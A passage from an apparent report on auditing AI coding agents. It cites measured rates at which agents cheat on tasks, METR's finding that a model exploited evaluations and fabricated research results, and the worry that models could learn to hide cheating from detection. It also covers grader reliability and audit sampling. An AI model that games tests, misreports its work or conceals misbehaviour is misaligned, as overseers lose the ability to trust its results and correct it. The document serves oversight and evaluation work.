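Long jobs also deserve more attention. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents completed 44.4% of features with two stages but only 1.5% of those with five or more. Other warning signs are changes to test files, a failure the agent dismissed without checking, and a report of complete success after a disorderly run.

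Auditing only the changes that look risky misses the risks that nobody expected, such as a wording change that stops the payment page from loading. A team can guard against this by also auditing a few low-risk changes at random. If ten of these audits find no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 26%, but the evidence builds up as the team does more audits over the weeks.

### How often agents cheat

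In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of whether 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Its definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected, as in the shared-storage test.

The share of runs in which a model cheated ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so models from one company can differ greatly. The scenarios were designed to detect cheating, so these rates don't predict how often a model will cheat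 in a team's own work. But differences this large are a good reason to audit some models' work more closely than others'.

Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. According to Metavert, at least 16% of these successes were illegitimate, which METR explains as the agent exploiting the evaluation or otherwise cheating. At that rate, if a program reported a 50% success rate on such tasks, the legitimate rate would be at most 42%.

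A month later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in its ReAct harness. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
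| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or over 16 months of progress at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

None of the three treatments measures the model's ability well. Counting cheating as failure may understate it, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considered none of the figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. But counting cheating as failure is clearly right for someone deciding whether to delegate work, because a model that cheats doesn't deliver the result they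 asked for.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI agrees with METR that the model cheated. In documentation for the model quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models appear to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A low rate such as Astra's 0.8% could therefore mean that a model rarely cheats or that it hides cheating well. Gray Swan's results show no sign of hiding, but they can't rule it out.

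### Who audits the auditor?

Much of this evidence comes from models that graded other models, mainly because human review is expensive. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao and colleagues used model-drafted labels because they judged it "prohibitively expensive" for people to label all 1,794 runs unaided. At the pace of Barke and colleagues' annotators, that would have taken one person 600 to 720 hours.

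Wang and colleagues relied on models even more. Three models labelled each stage independently, the majority decided, and the first author settled the cases in which all three disagreed. The first author also labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers:

| Question about the agent | Human agreed with the models |
|---|---|
| What was the strongest check it ran? | 175 of 180 (97%) |
| Did its last test run pass? | 163 of 179 (91%) |
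| Did its tests cover the acceptance criteria? | 161 of 180 (89%) |
| Why did it stop? | 165 of 180 (92%) |
| Did it have evidence for dismissing a failure? | 41 of 44 (93%) |
| Did it notice its earlier error? | 56 of 60 (93%) |

The 93% agreement on whether the agent noticed its earlier errors is little evidence that the models can recognise the rare cases in which it did. In nearly all of the relevant stages, the models concluded that the agent had missed its error, so someone who always gave that answer would have matched them about as often as the human reviewer did. Always naming the last step scored well on *τ*-bench for the same reason. The figure does support the claim that agents usually miss their errors.

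Most of these questions can also be answered from the trajectory. Judging why a run failed or whether code is correct is harder for graders. The two Claude models in the six-harness study often classified failures differently, and GPT-5.6 Sol's code review in *AgentSWE* barely distinguished failed deliveries from the rest.

A grader may also favour work by its own model family. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the newly built agents in *AgentSWE*, including those it had built. It gave its own agents an average score of 13.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 19.1, so any favouritism wasn't enough to put its own agents first. A team can lower this risk by choosing a grader from a different company than the agent's model.

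When a fault is rare, most of the flags raised by even an accurate grader can be false alarms. Suppose agents cheat in 2% of 1,000 runs, and a grader catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 4% of the honest runs. It flags 18 of the 20 runs with cheating and about 39 of the 980 honest ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. If half of the runs involved cheating, about 96% of the same grader's flags would be correct.

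A team that rejected every flagged run would therefore discard many honest ones. If a person instead spent 20 minutes reviewing each of the 57 flagged runs, they would find 18 of the 20 cheating runs in 19 hours. Reviewing all 1,000 runs would take about 333 hours. To check that the grader misses only two, someone also has to read a random sample of the unflagged runs. The sample has to be large, because 100 unflagged runs would include at least one of the two only about a fifth of the time.
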